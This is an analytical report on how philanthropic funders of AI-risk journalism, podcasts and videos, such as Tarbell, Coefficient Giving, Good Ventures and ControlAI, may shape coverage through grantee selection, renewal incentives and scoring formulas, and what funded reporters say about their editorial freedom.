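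Host newsrooms provide a real check, since Bloomberg or Time can easily refuse a zealot, but they choose only from candidates Tarbell has already selected. Report for America, which places reporters in local newsrooms, has moved to a similar design in Washington state. According to Kent Reporter's *More details, and friction, around Washington news fellowship* (2026), the organisers select candidates and newsrooms then decide which one to hire. One local owner complained that the required salary of $62,000 was far above local pay, but applied anyway. Newsrooms there must usually pay half the salary in the first year, which gives them a reason to be selective. Tarbell has offered its hosts fully funded reporters, so an editor has less to lose by accepting a candidate who is merely good enough.

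Through its new institutional fund, Tarbell also chooses outlets, and the host newsroom has no separate say in the selection because it is the grantee. At typical award sizes, the $10 million would cover between 20 and 200 grants. Each choice could therefore determine whether a newsroom has an AI team at all.

### The complaint about rejected applicants

In November 2026 Amuse on X alleged that Tarbell filters out applicants who like AI. Its author had applied for a reporting grant and asked several working journalists to apply too. Tarbell rejected the author and every journalist the author knew who was favourable to AI or data centres, "or even neutral". The newsletter accepts that Tarbell doesn't dictate what its grantees write, but argues that Tarbell doesn't need to, because it asks applicants what they intend to cover and funds those whose plans suit it.

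The argument is sound as a description of how selection can work, but the complaint is weak evidence that Tarbell works this way. The newsletter doesn't report how many people applied, what they pitched or how often other applicants succeed. If one pitch in ten won a grant, whatever its slant, six applicants would all fail 53% of the time. If the rate were 1%, as it seems to be for the fellowship, all six would fail 94% of the time. Such odds are common in the field. *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reported more than 2,200 applications for 10 places at the online magazine.

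The complaint also has no comparison group. The author says the grants went to people who had told Tarbell what it wanted to hear, but shows no winning pitches and doesn't say how many critics of AI were also turned down. Some pitches may have been rejected for lack of reach or experience. Judges may also dislike a pitch that states its conclusion before the reporting starts, whatever that conclusion is.

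Tarbell could settle much of this with data it presumably has. Outsiders could take every pitch from a round, remove the names, and mark each one as favourable, neutral or critical without knowing which had won. With 300 pitches, 60 of them favourable, and 30 grants, about 6 favourable pitches would win if slant made no difference, and the chance of none winning would be less than one in a thousand. The outsiders would then need to compare pitches with similar scores for experience and feasibility, in case the favourable ones were weaker. For the fellowship, pass rates at each stage would show whether any tilt comes from Tarbell's selection or the newsrooms'.

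Some funders already publish part of this. The think tank New America reports what its fellowship applicants want to work on. Its *Who Applied* (2024) shows, for example, that the share proposing domestic policy projects rose from 10% in 2023 to 18% in 2024. These figures cover applicants' subjects but not their opinions. Tarbell could hardly ask applicants for their opinions, because that would look like the ideological test it says it doesn't apply. But it could publish the subjects of all the pitches it receives alongside those of the winning pitches.

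Until somebody does this, the charge that Tarbell rejects people for liking AI remains unproven. But people worried about AI are probably more common among its fellows than among reporters generally, given where it recruited and what it asked for in 2025.

### Funders with other tastes

The Ford Foundation stated its aims more bluntly than Tarbell did. It approved $275,000 in April 2024 and another $250,000 in May 2025 for the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that pays for reporting projects. The foundation says both grants are meant to train 1,000 journalists and so turn policy debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios".

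That takes a side in an ongoing dispute. Many researchers and campaigners think warnings of catastrophe distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, and Ford wanted journalists to help shift the debate towards those harms. The effect on any one reporter is probably small, because the training costs only $525 per person and the trainees return to their own editors. But if Coefficient Giving had paid to train 1,000 journalists to shift the debate towards catastrophe, its critics would often quote the grant description.

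The Pulitzer Center also selects reporters directly. Its September 2026 announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, introduces nine journalists who will each get up to $25,000 to spend ten months on subjects such as data centres, surveillance and the models governments use to make decisions. In it, the Center accuses Big Tech of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". A reporter who wants to investigate whether laboratories can control their strongest systems might reasonably conclude that this is the wrong place to apply. Like Tarbell, the Center also wants results, and each fellow must now carry out an impact plan to get the findings to communities and policymakers.

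In the invented example, a second funder of this kind might add 10 reporters, only 2 of whom are worried about catastrophe. The beat would then have 30 worried reporters out of 60, bringing the share back to 50%. The two grants offset each other only on catastrophe. Some reporters distrust AI companies because of surveillance and others because of extinction risk, so the grants reinforce each other on whether the industry deserves suspicion.

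Funders with opposing leanings run fellowships too. The Novak fellowship, conceived by the columnist Robert Novak, has supported American journalists since 1994. Its organisers told Townhall (2017) that they have no ideological litmus test but "look kindly upon applicants with perspectives to the right of center". The Fund for American Studies (TFAS), which runs it, complains in *Center for Excellence In Journalism* that too few conservative and libertarian journalists get early opportunities. The fellowship's leaning is therefore clear to readers, and Tarbell's 2025 wording was nearly as frank. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a big investor in AI, chose 65 people from more than 2,000 applicants for its own media fellowship, according to a16z. That programme trains people who work in media and technology rather than newsroom reporters, but they will also be telling the public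 about AI.

Coefficient Giving's own grants don't all favour alarm about AI either. The Washington Examiner reports that in June 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Examiner treats this grant as part of the same pattern, because The Argument went on to publish pieces critical of AI companies. But the grant's stated purpose was close to the opposite of promoting alarm, and the critical pieces suggest that the outlet wrote what it liked.

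### Selection against alarm

Some of the people who fear AI most think the big funders select against them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has written that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for one because they could lose their influence with the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly worries that safety advocates have become too cozy with those companies. If they are right, funders turn away the people who say most plainly that AI development should stop.

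Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, has given a different explanation of why it declines projects, mostly in answer to people who thought it avoided right-of-centre policy work. He wrote that his team had looked for such work for years and had millions of dollars available for it, but had found few projects that met its standard for reducing catastrophic risk. He conceded that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, considered itself the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy.

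Muehlhauser's remarks about public argument bear more directly on Elmore's claim. He thinks that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably end in disaster, and that people who are surer of this than he is should say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he credits most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A grantmaker who believes this will rate a public campaign low even if they don't want to protect an AI company. One critic replied that Open Philanthropy doesn't meet most of the people who could do good work, because of its own earlier choices. Tarbell faces much the same objection about its pool of applicants.

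Elmore's explanation and Muehlhauser's both predict few grants for pause campaigns, so the lack of grants can't show which is right. The same donors don't seem to avoid other criticism of the companies. Muehlhauser shared a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies, but it was a convenience sample and wrongly included writers at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. Tarbell is better evidence, since it gets most of its money from Coefficient and its first focus area is accountability reporting on companies that include Anthropic. A donor anxious to keep its access to the laboratories would be unlikely to pay for that. Still, a donor could be comfortable funding investigations that only embarrass a company but not campaigns for a pause, which would stop the company's main business.

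People who want to make media about a pause can still seek funding from the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both pay for videos. If the larger philanthropies leave the strongest warnings to these two groups, the public will tend to see those warnings in sponsored videos, while reporters whom Tarbell places in newsrooms write the more cautious coverage.

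## Does the need for the next grant change what gets made?

Grants in this field often last only a year or two, so grantees soon need the same funder again. The incentive to secure renewal applies even when the funder keeps its promise not to interfere. If it leads a writer to drop or soften a piece, the funder may never find out.

### What a critical article could cost

Suppose an outlet with a budget of $300,000 a year is considering an article that criticises one of its funders. The editor guesses that publishing it would lower the chance of renewal from 80% to 75%. If the funder covers 90% of the budget, the grant is worth $270,000 and the article has an expected cost of 5% of that, or $13,500. If the funder covers 20%, the grant is worth $60,000 and the expected cost is $3,000.

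A newsletter that charges $100 a year would need 135 new subscribers to make up the first loss but only 30 to make up the second, and a good critical article might well bring in 30. The first loss is also more dangerous than the figure of 135 suggests, because losing 90% of its income would probably close the outlet, while losing 20% would mean a bad year and perhaps one layoff.

The 5 points are the editor's guess, which may be wrong, so a funder who would never hold an article against anybody can still cause an editor to drop it. The funder could help by renewing the grant of a grantee who has criticised it and making sure other grantees hear about the renewal.

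Having several funders protects an outlet only if they react differently to the same article. With five funders at 20% each, an article that annoys one of them costs $3,000, but an article that annoys all five costs $15,000, which is more than the outlet with one dominant funder stood to lose. Tarbell's two largest donors both fear an AI catastrophe and invested early in Anthropic, so the second donor gives Tarbell less protection than one with different views and investments would.

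A longer grant puts more money at stake in each renewal, but it also gives the funder's annoyance at an article more time to fade. A three-year grant covering 90% of the budget is worth $810,000, so a 5-point drop in the chance of renewal would cost $40,500, three times as much as with a one-year grant. But an article from the first year is at least two years old when the funder decides. If the drop has shrunk to 1 point by then, the expected cost is $8,100, and the outlet is better off than with a one-year grant if the drop is less than about 1.7 points. It also has longer to look for other money. In the last year of the grant, though, it has more to lose than an outlet on one-year grants, unless the funder has promised to decide early or to pay for an extra year if it ends its support.

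### Good Ventures and Lightcone

The best-documented case of a funder withdrawing from an organization near AI risk media is that of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument about AI catastrophe, and an events campus called Lighthaven. It is also behind the website of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, according to *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025). It publishes a great deal of the material that newsrooms and video makers draw on, though it isn't a newsroom itself.

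Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) lists two grants worth $2.96 million over two years. Most of the money was for LessWrong and exploratory projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it was leaving a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It said that expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

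Later that year, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave his side in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024). He wrote that Good Ventures would accept no more recommendations to fund Lightcone. The bar covered projects that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", meaning work to support the circle of people around LessWrong. Habryka found its limits confusing. Open Philanthropy's own 2020 survey of people working on its priorities had ranked LessWrong second for cost-effectiveness among the organisations he lists, ahead of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

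Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million, only partly because of Good Ventures. Another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, had collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto business, and Lightcone had to return about half of what it had received from the fund.

Habryka's explanation is that concern for the reputation of its donor, Moskovitz, had narrowed what Open Philanthropy could support. He argued on a podcast, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka claimed, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation as well as good, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode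 but sent a written reply, which the hosts read out at the end.

Moskovitz had already answered much of this in June 2024, in a public exchange in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), a post by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger. He first agreed that Habryka's guess about reputation and "weird" projects was basically right, then withdrew this because he thought readers had misunderstood him. He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a way to see it. Each new area also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He felt responsible for what his money did and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave all of it to the staff. In a comment on a forum copy of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a listener defending him thought that reducing all this to a concern for his reputation left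 out a lot, mostly in ways that made him look bad.

For a grantee, the two explanations have much the same result. Lightcone lost the money because the donor did not want to answer for it, and a better forum would not have changed that. Moskovitz said he did not want to wake up to find somebody he loathed getting a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". That concern applies closely to newsrooms and podcasts, which give people platforms every day, including people their donors can't stand.

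Another of his examples suggests that an intermediary protects a donor from blame less than it seems to. Moskovitz had once proposed endowing an independent organisation to make the odder grants, so that Good Ventures could say the decisions were out of its hands. His team told him this was naive. Many people in San Francisco already blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, whom he hadn't voted for, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed the attorney. A donor who expects to be blamed for whatever his grants lead to has a reason to care what an intermediary such as Tarbell funds, even if it has a firewall. There is no evidence that Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving has acted on that reason in Tarbell's case.

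Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he had not intended and would try to reduce. He was relying on Habryka's account of how people felt, so the admission adds little independent evidence. His account of his own power is more useful. He wrote that it came from Open Philanthropy "not having alternate funding sources", not from any formal control, and that he would be happy to leave its board. He also said he would choose to be less open about particular decisions, because critics used every detail against him. That is understandable, but grantees who don't know what could lose them funding will probably avoid more than they need to.

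Open Philanthropy's staff were more conciliatory. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise, called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" and asked other donors to contribute. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, wrote in late 2024 that his colleagues advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and in a year had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from them, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. In October 2025 Berger said that Good Ventures would again consider some of the excluded areas, including the moral status of AI systems and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

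Muehlhauser and Habryka disagree about whether grantees lose money for criticising their funder. Muehlhauser thought it normal for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and said it had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that a grantee who publicly criticised Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well lose a grant. He named no one this had happened to. His own case isn't clear evidence either way, because Good Ventures stopped funding a whole category of work rather than one outspoken grantee.

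Good Ventures gave up less than 5% of its grantmaking, so the average dollar's risk of being cut in the whole withdrawal was slightly smaller than the 5-point risk the editor fears from one article. That guess is probably too high for an ordinary critical piece and too low for one that ties the donor to something he finds embarrassing.

Lightcone survived. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another crypto entrepreneur, gave it $1 million each in 2023. In December 2025 it was still looking for about $2 million for the following year. By 2026 Habryka had launched a project to reform grantmaking that handles $35 million a quarter, according to *Oliver Habryka interview: good discourse needs leadership*. He hasn't softened his criticism. In the 2024 exchange he told Moskovitz that Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's grants were, taken together, quite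 bad for the world. But he had already lost the funding, so he risked less by saying this than somebody with an application pending would have.

### Who has kept quiet?

First-hand reports of self-censorship in the field are few, and none of the clear ones comes from a journalist or video maker. The best known concerns two academics, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a critique of research on human extinction in 2021. They reported arguments with colleagues over whether publishing it would cost them funding, but acknowledged that the fear might be unfounded. One defender of Open Philanthropy replied that the funder gave regular grants to the Oxford institute where one of the two worked, and thought it inconceivable that the institute would lose them over the critique. Both accounts can be true, since people can put pressure on a colleague over a threat that doesn't exist.

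Most other reports are second-hand. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* is by a software engineer who was surprised to hear of people suppressing their own criticisms. The worst outcome the engineer could imagine, after angering everyone who hires or funds in the field, was going back to ordinary software work. A reporter who has only covered AI has a much worse fallback, because the news industry is shrinking.

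Funders have little need to criticise a grantee openly, because they can decline to renew the grant. *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who, around EA* makes the general point that people with power over others can usually get what they want without a public campaign. Muehlhauser says that most of the guesses he has heard about why his team turned somebody down were wrong. If so, grantees are learning from mistaken rumours, and some are probably avoiding subjects that no funder minds.

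SFF, the fund that handles much of Tallinn's giving, has set a clearer limit. In Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a mid-2026 conversation, Habryka described a recent SFF policy that permanently cuts off funding to anyone who does something that remotely looks like advocating violence, including telling a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. He said the rule had a "huge amount of chilling effects". Habryka helped build SFF's grantmaking system and was planning a rival to it, so he is both well informed and an interested party.

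The fund has an obvious motive for the rule, because it pays for warnings about AI and has good reason to keep its distance from violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that people in the industry blamed the rhetoric of AI "doomers". But if Habryka describes the rule correctly, it also covers fiction and comedy, which video makers use all the time, and punishes a misjudged joke with a lifetime ban, which is far worse than losing one renewal. A cautious scriptwriter would therefore cut a scene that might break the rule.

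No published survey seems to have asked people who make AI risk media whether they hold back criticism of funders or AI companies, so the lack of evidence gives little reason to think they do or don't. A useful survey would ask about specific stories they dropped in the past year, and ask AI reporters without grants the same questions. Even an anonymous survey would miss some cases, because a detailed complaint about a funder often reveals which grant it concerns.

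### Scoring the videos

How a creator tries to win the next grant depends on what the funder counts as success. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, of the funding platform Manifund, ranked YouTube channels and podcasts on AI safety by cost-effectiveness. They calculated a video's viewer-minutes by multiplying its views by its length and by the share of it that people watched. When creators did not supply their own data, Abramovitch and Chen usually assumed that share was a third. They counted the creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. They then multiplied the viewer-minutes by three weights and divided by the cost.

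| Weight | What the evaluator judges | Usual range | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | How influential or promising the viewers are | 0.1 to 100 | 1 is a person picked at random from the whole world |
| Fidelity | How well the video conveys an important message | 0.01 to 10 | 1 is an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber |
| Alignment | How close the message is to the evaluator's own | −1 to 1 | 1 is the message the evaluator most wants viewers to hear |

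The alignment weight scores how far a video's message agrees with the evaluator's views. Abramovitch and Chen give the example of an evaluator who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and likes the message "pause AI" half as much. That person would score a pause video at 0.5 and a video calling for AI development to go as fast as possible at −1.

For example, two videos might each cost $10,000 and get 100,000 viewer-minutes, with an audience weight of 4 and a fidelity weight of 0.5. The first earns 20 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar if the evaluator fully agrees with it. The second earns 10 if it argues for a pause and scores 0.5 for alignment. Its maker could match the first video by doubling the audience or, at lower cost, by changing the message.

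Nobody has shown that a funder pays creators by this formula. Abramovitch and Chen said it should not cause large shifts in funding, called the alignment weight perhaps the most subjective of the three, and invited readers to use their own values. But one commenter expected the ranking to be a useful comparison for some applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of Tarbell's smaller donors.

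The creators took the ranking seriously, probably because they expected funders to look at it. Michael Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, said that it understated his viewer-minutes about tenfold and that the right figure was 160 per dollar, not 18. Miles said that the study had overestimated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, so he was at least 12 times as cost-effective as it implied. The host of Doom Debates, a channel near the bottom of the ranking, objected that the method ignored future growth. Abramovitch replied that creators in general wanted the analysis done in whatever way gave them better numbers.

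Other critics questioned the measure. One compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than how much malaria they prevent. Another recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok clips far ahead of everyone else. The audience weights were based partly on conversations with about 50 people, most of whom Abramovitch met around AI safety gatherings in San Francisco. Nearly all of them thought of Miles first, and he got a weight of 12, three times that of the animated channel Rational Animations.

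The alignment weight drew much less criticism. Trazzi scored his own TikTok clips at 0.75 on it, explaining that he did not always fully agree with what he posted. Under that reading, a creator loses a quarter of his score for airing opinions he doesn't share, which an editor would normally count in his favour.

Some groups measure persuasion more directly. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that mostly works through traditional media, wrote in the same discussion that it surveys people before and after they see a media item. Its main measure is the share who change their minds about whether AI could end humanity, which averages 22%. ControlAI, the campaign group that sponsors videos, considers an email to a politician a useful result. Trazzi reported that one YouTuber's video devoted to getting viewers to write produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views.

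These are sensible measures for a campaign, but if a funder used them to decide on renewals, a careful video that left viewers less worried would count as a failure. Tarbell's published criteria for its reporting grants include impact and reach but not agreement.

### Pressure from the audience

Creators who don't need grants still need viewers. Drew Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title of a video to attract viewers, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. No funder is known to have asked him to.

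That pull can be strong. One creator in the discussion of the rankings reported earning $4 to $7 in advertising per 1,000 views. At those rates, 10 million views would bring in roughly $40,000 to $70,000, while the editor in the example stood to lose $13,500 by offending a dominant funder. Spartz had spent about $100,000 on all the videos on his channel, not counting his own time, so a single video with that many views could pay for about half of them.

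He has since moved away from industry news and towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that telling such stories evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction last among its worries about AI, after lost jobs and damaged relationships. People apparently click on videos about dangers they don't rank very high, so a frightening video's view count is a poor guide to what its viewers believe.

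Funders and audiences can also push in the same direction. Spartz's channel was among the most cost-effective in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, partly because it earned money from its viewers. A funder who renewed grants based on viewer-minutes would have rewarded the new title too.

Relying on subscriptions instead of grants changes the pressure on a writer but doesn't remove it. When Understanding AI took over Kai Williams's salary from Tarbell, its editor told paying subscribers that their money now made Williams's work possible. A newsletter loses almost no money when one subscriber leaves, so Williams can risk annoying any one of them. He can't so easily annoy all of them at once, and people who pay for a newsletter about AI presumably share some opinions about AI. Comparing his articles from before and after the switch would be a rare chance to test how a funder affects content, because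 the writer, editor and publication stayed the same.

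## What do funded creators and journalists say about their own freedom?

Funded journalists and creators know whether a funder ever asked them to change a draft, which outsiders can rarely find out. Those who have spoken publicly mostly say their funders don't interfere, though some mean that no funder reads or approves their work and others that no funder picks their subjects. None of them says the money made no difference, which is unsurprising because the grants are meant to pay for more reporting.

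### Fellows and grantees

Lynette Bye, who became a Tarbell fellow at the start of 2024, makes the plainest statement about editorial freedom. In *AI Journalist*, on a personal website, Bye discloses that Open Philanthropy partly funds the fellowship and says that neither Open Philanthropy nor Tarbell has "any editorial control over what I write". The statement probably predates November 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

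Bye is a good source on Tarbell, because the fellowship includes mentoring and a fellow would notice a mentor who gave orders. Bye's statement is weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, since a fellow has little reason to deal with Tarbell's donors. "Control" is also a narrow word, since a mentor could suggest an angle without controlling the work.

Bye seems to have been interested in AI before receiving the fellowship. Bye says AI became too important not to write about, and the fellowship then made it possible to do so full-time. Bye also discloses having a partner at Google DeepMind and promises not to report casual talk at social events without checking first. Ties like these could affect coverage as much as a grant does.

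Shakeel Hashim, who now edits Transformer, has been more open than most about what Tarbell hopes to change. Filan (2025) interviewed him for *38.4*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, when he was both Tarbell's grants director and the writer of Transformer. Hashim said Tarbell wanted to build a community of journalists who cover AI "with the seriousness we think it deserves". He thought most journalists doubted that AI could ever do nearly everything a person can, let alone soon. He called their scepticism justified, because technologists have often promised to change the world and failed. But he wanted reporters to treat such AI as a hypothetical and ask what it would mean for the economy, politics or the climate.

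Hashim also said that Tarbell spends a lot of time introducing fellows to experts, partly so that fellows know whom to contact later. Choosing sources is part of editorial independence. A fellow who later quotes an expert met through Tarbell could honestly say that nobody suggested the quote, even though Tarbell would have affected who appeared in the story.

Transformer makes the broadest promise, that its funders do not select, review or influence its stories. Its staff can vouch for the first two, since they would know if Coefficient Giving had asked for a draft. They can be less sure about influence, because a writer may go easier on a subject without noticing.

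Transformer also claims independence from Tarbell, its publisher. In January 2025 Hashim was both choosing Tarbell's grantees and writing Transformer. These two roles did not necessarily harm the newsletter, but they make its separation from Tarbell less clear than that of an outlet like Bloomberg.

In October 2026, Tarbell announced a grant to Machine Gods, Kevin Roose's podcast with Casey Newton. According to Abu-Fadel, Roose told Semafor at the time that Newton had worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions there. Roose was describing Newton's experience rather than his own, and their new show was getting Tarbell's money. He also could not yet say how Tarbell would treat Machine Gods, which launched later that month.

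Roose has described the show's approach as "AI realism", which treats AI as neither utopia nor catastrophe, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a partisan site that accuses Tarbell's grantees of pursuing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But it has no reason to invent its report that the show credits Tarbell and two other philanthropic funders, the Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective, at the end of at least two episodes.

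Newton's written disclosures are unusually detailed about his fiancé's job at Anthropic. Platformer's *Ethics policy*, updated in February 2026, states that the fiancé found the job independently of Newton, that the company didn't know of the relationship when the fiancé applied, and that he won't be a source for Newton's reporting. Newton promises to link to this disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. Readers can check whether he keeps that promise, which they can't do with a general statement that nobody interferes.

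The policy doesn't mention Tarbell, although it lists a healthcare subsidy from Substack, which used to host Platformer, and free help with moving to a new platform. Newton may have disclosed Tarbell's support elsewhere, for example beside a fellow's articles. Still, the omission is surprising because the policy is detailed enough to cover branded coffee cups.

### The newsrooms that host fellows

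Editors are well placed to notice if Tarbell meddles with assignments, because they hand them out. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani in December 2025 that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows. They would not speak on the record, perhaps because they didn't want to join a public fight with OpenAI, but their anonymity means their reputations won't suffer if their assurances turn out to be wrong.

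Newsrooms also have a practical reason to defend the fellowship. The Washington Examiner notes that NBC took on its fellow, whose salary a third party pays, a month before NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025. An editor who is losing staff will probably think well of a reporter the newsroom doesn't have to pay. And even a completely candid editor can't know which stories a fellow decided not to pitch.

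Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, told Tani that Coefficient has "no involvement in coverage decisions" and every reason to believe that Tarbell and the newsrooms keep to fair editorial standards. Bajekal can probably confirm Coefficient's lack of involvement from the inside, but is trusting Tarbell and the newsrooms on editorial standards. That trust may rest on some experience of newsrooms, since Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows.

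Semafor, where Tani works, hosted a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani doesn't say why, and the reason could be anything from poor drafts to second thoughts about the funder. The episode shows that a host can end a placement quickly, which makes it harder for Tarbell to push unwanted stories into a newsroom.

Tani's outlet, Semafor, had left the programme, and he argued that editors should think twice about taking journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. Yet he also wrote that the fellows have complete editorial independence, and that some of their work had been positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes him one of the better witnesses in the dispute, since someone who wanted to discredit the fellowship would have left that out. But he doesn't say how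 he knows the fellows are independent, and may have relied on the same anonymous people.

The Guardian has defended a similar arrangement with the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, which supports its series on how AI is changing work. When the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation asked about the series in April 2026, a Guardian spokesperson called it "fully and completely editorially independent" of its funding sources, according to BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), a partisan account. The Omidyar Network's reply added little, since it partly pointed to the Guardian's own description of the series. Neither reply came from the reporters who wrote the articles.

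### Video makers and podcasters

After ControlAI sponsored an episode of his SciShow channel, Hank Green said more about his opinions than about his contract. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted viewers to meet a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction. He also leaned towards doubting that AI would kill us.

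That remark counts in his favour, because a creator hoping for more money from ControlAI would have had a reason not to make it. It shows that the payment did not buy his public opinion, but not whether ControlAI saw the script or asked for changes.

Janet Oganah, who took part in the Frame Fellowship, also mildly criticised the AI safety community. At the fellowship's closing event in Berkeley, she told The Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room" and that many people elsewhere may be starting to feel the effects of AI in a completely different way. Her willingness to say this at the event may suggest she didn't feel she had to please the organisers, though she wasn't commenting on the fellowship's rules.

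Drew Spartz of Species has explained his choices in detail, including his move from industry news to stories about AI takeover, and his stated reasons were about viewers. Creators can admit to chasing views with little embarrassment because it is normal on YouTube. Admitting that they try to please a funder would damage them, so their accounts probably overstate the influence of the audience relative to that of funders.

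Information about who funds creators is easier to find than statements about the terms. Chana Messinger, who works on 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel AI in Context, keeps a public list of people who make videos about AI safety, *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (Messinger, 2025). It records that the Future of Life Institute has funded the channel Siliconversations and that ControlAI supported a SciShow video. It does not give the conditions attached to either payment. Kurzgesagt and Veritasium, two very large science channels, appear only as "points of connection", which may just mean that someone has a contact there.

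Podcast credits often include funders' names but not what they expected in return. Filan, for example, ends his interview with Hashim by thanking his individual patrons and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks.

AI in Context is harder to judge by the usual test. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites the nonprofit's job board. When a reader asked Messinger why scriptwriting was the channel's main bottleneck, she replied that settling the structure, narrative, takeaways and emotional arc takes a long time. Employees of 80,000 Hours make those decisions, and the organisation already holds strong views about AI risk. Even if Coefficient has never seen a script, the channel lacks the kind of independence that a fellow at Bloomberg has.

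### Complaints, refusals and departures

People who say that a funder restricted them are much harder to find. Even amuse on X, whose author applied to Tarbell and was rejected, accepts that Tarbell doesn't dictate what its journalists write. An opponent's concession is usually valuable evidence, but this one is weaker because a rejected applicant has no inside knowledge of how Tarbell treats the people it accepts.

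The absence of complaints from fellows is more informative. Amuse on X and Freedom Bunker both wanted to show that Tarbell's money had shaped the coverage of Huang. A fellow's account of pressure would have been their best evidence, but neither cites one. Freedom Bunker acknowledges that no grant record ties money to a particular episode or article.

This silence is stronger evidence against interference if pressured fellows would be likely to speak up. Tarbell had 5 fellows in 2023, 8 in 2024 by Bye's count and 16 in 2025, a total of 29 before the latest class. Suppose each fellow whom Tarbell had pressed to change a story had a 10% chance of telling a reporter. If Tarbell had pressed all 29, the chance that none spoke up would be about 5%. If it had pressed only 3, the chance would be 73%.

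The silence is good evidence against routine interference but almost no evidence against an occasional case. The 10% is a guess, and it may be too high for young reporters who want to stay on the AI beat. Their chances of speaking also aren't independent, since they share the same job market and reasons to keep quiet.

The controversy over Chorus, the political influencer programme, suggests that restrictive terms do become public, since reporters saw its contracts and participants then discussed them openly. The creators who work with FLI and ControlAI are just as willing to speak publicly, and their agreements may be milder. But FLI and ControlAI have paid fewer people and faced far less scrutiny, so the lack of public complaints from their creators is weaker evidence of editorial freedom than the lack of complaints from Tarbell's fellows.

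The clearest refusal of money in the field was Tarbell's return of its Manifund donations, in protest at a hiring decision that had nothing to do with content. Tarbell will evidently give up small sums to protect its reputation, but it has not had to decide whether to give up a large one to protect a story.

Michael Trazzi said he did not always fully agree with what he posted in his TikTok clips. The most likely explanation is harmless, although the remark comes close to an admission of limited freedom. Someone who posts clips of other people talking will often disagree with them, just as a newspaper editor disagrees with some of the opinion pages.

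### How much the statements can prove

Nearly all the speakers had a current or recent tie to the payer.

| Speaker | Payer and payment | Date of statement | What the speaker claims | Tie to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
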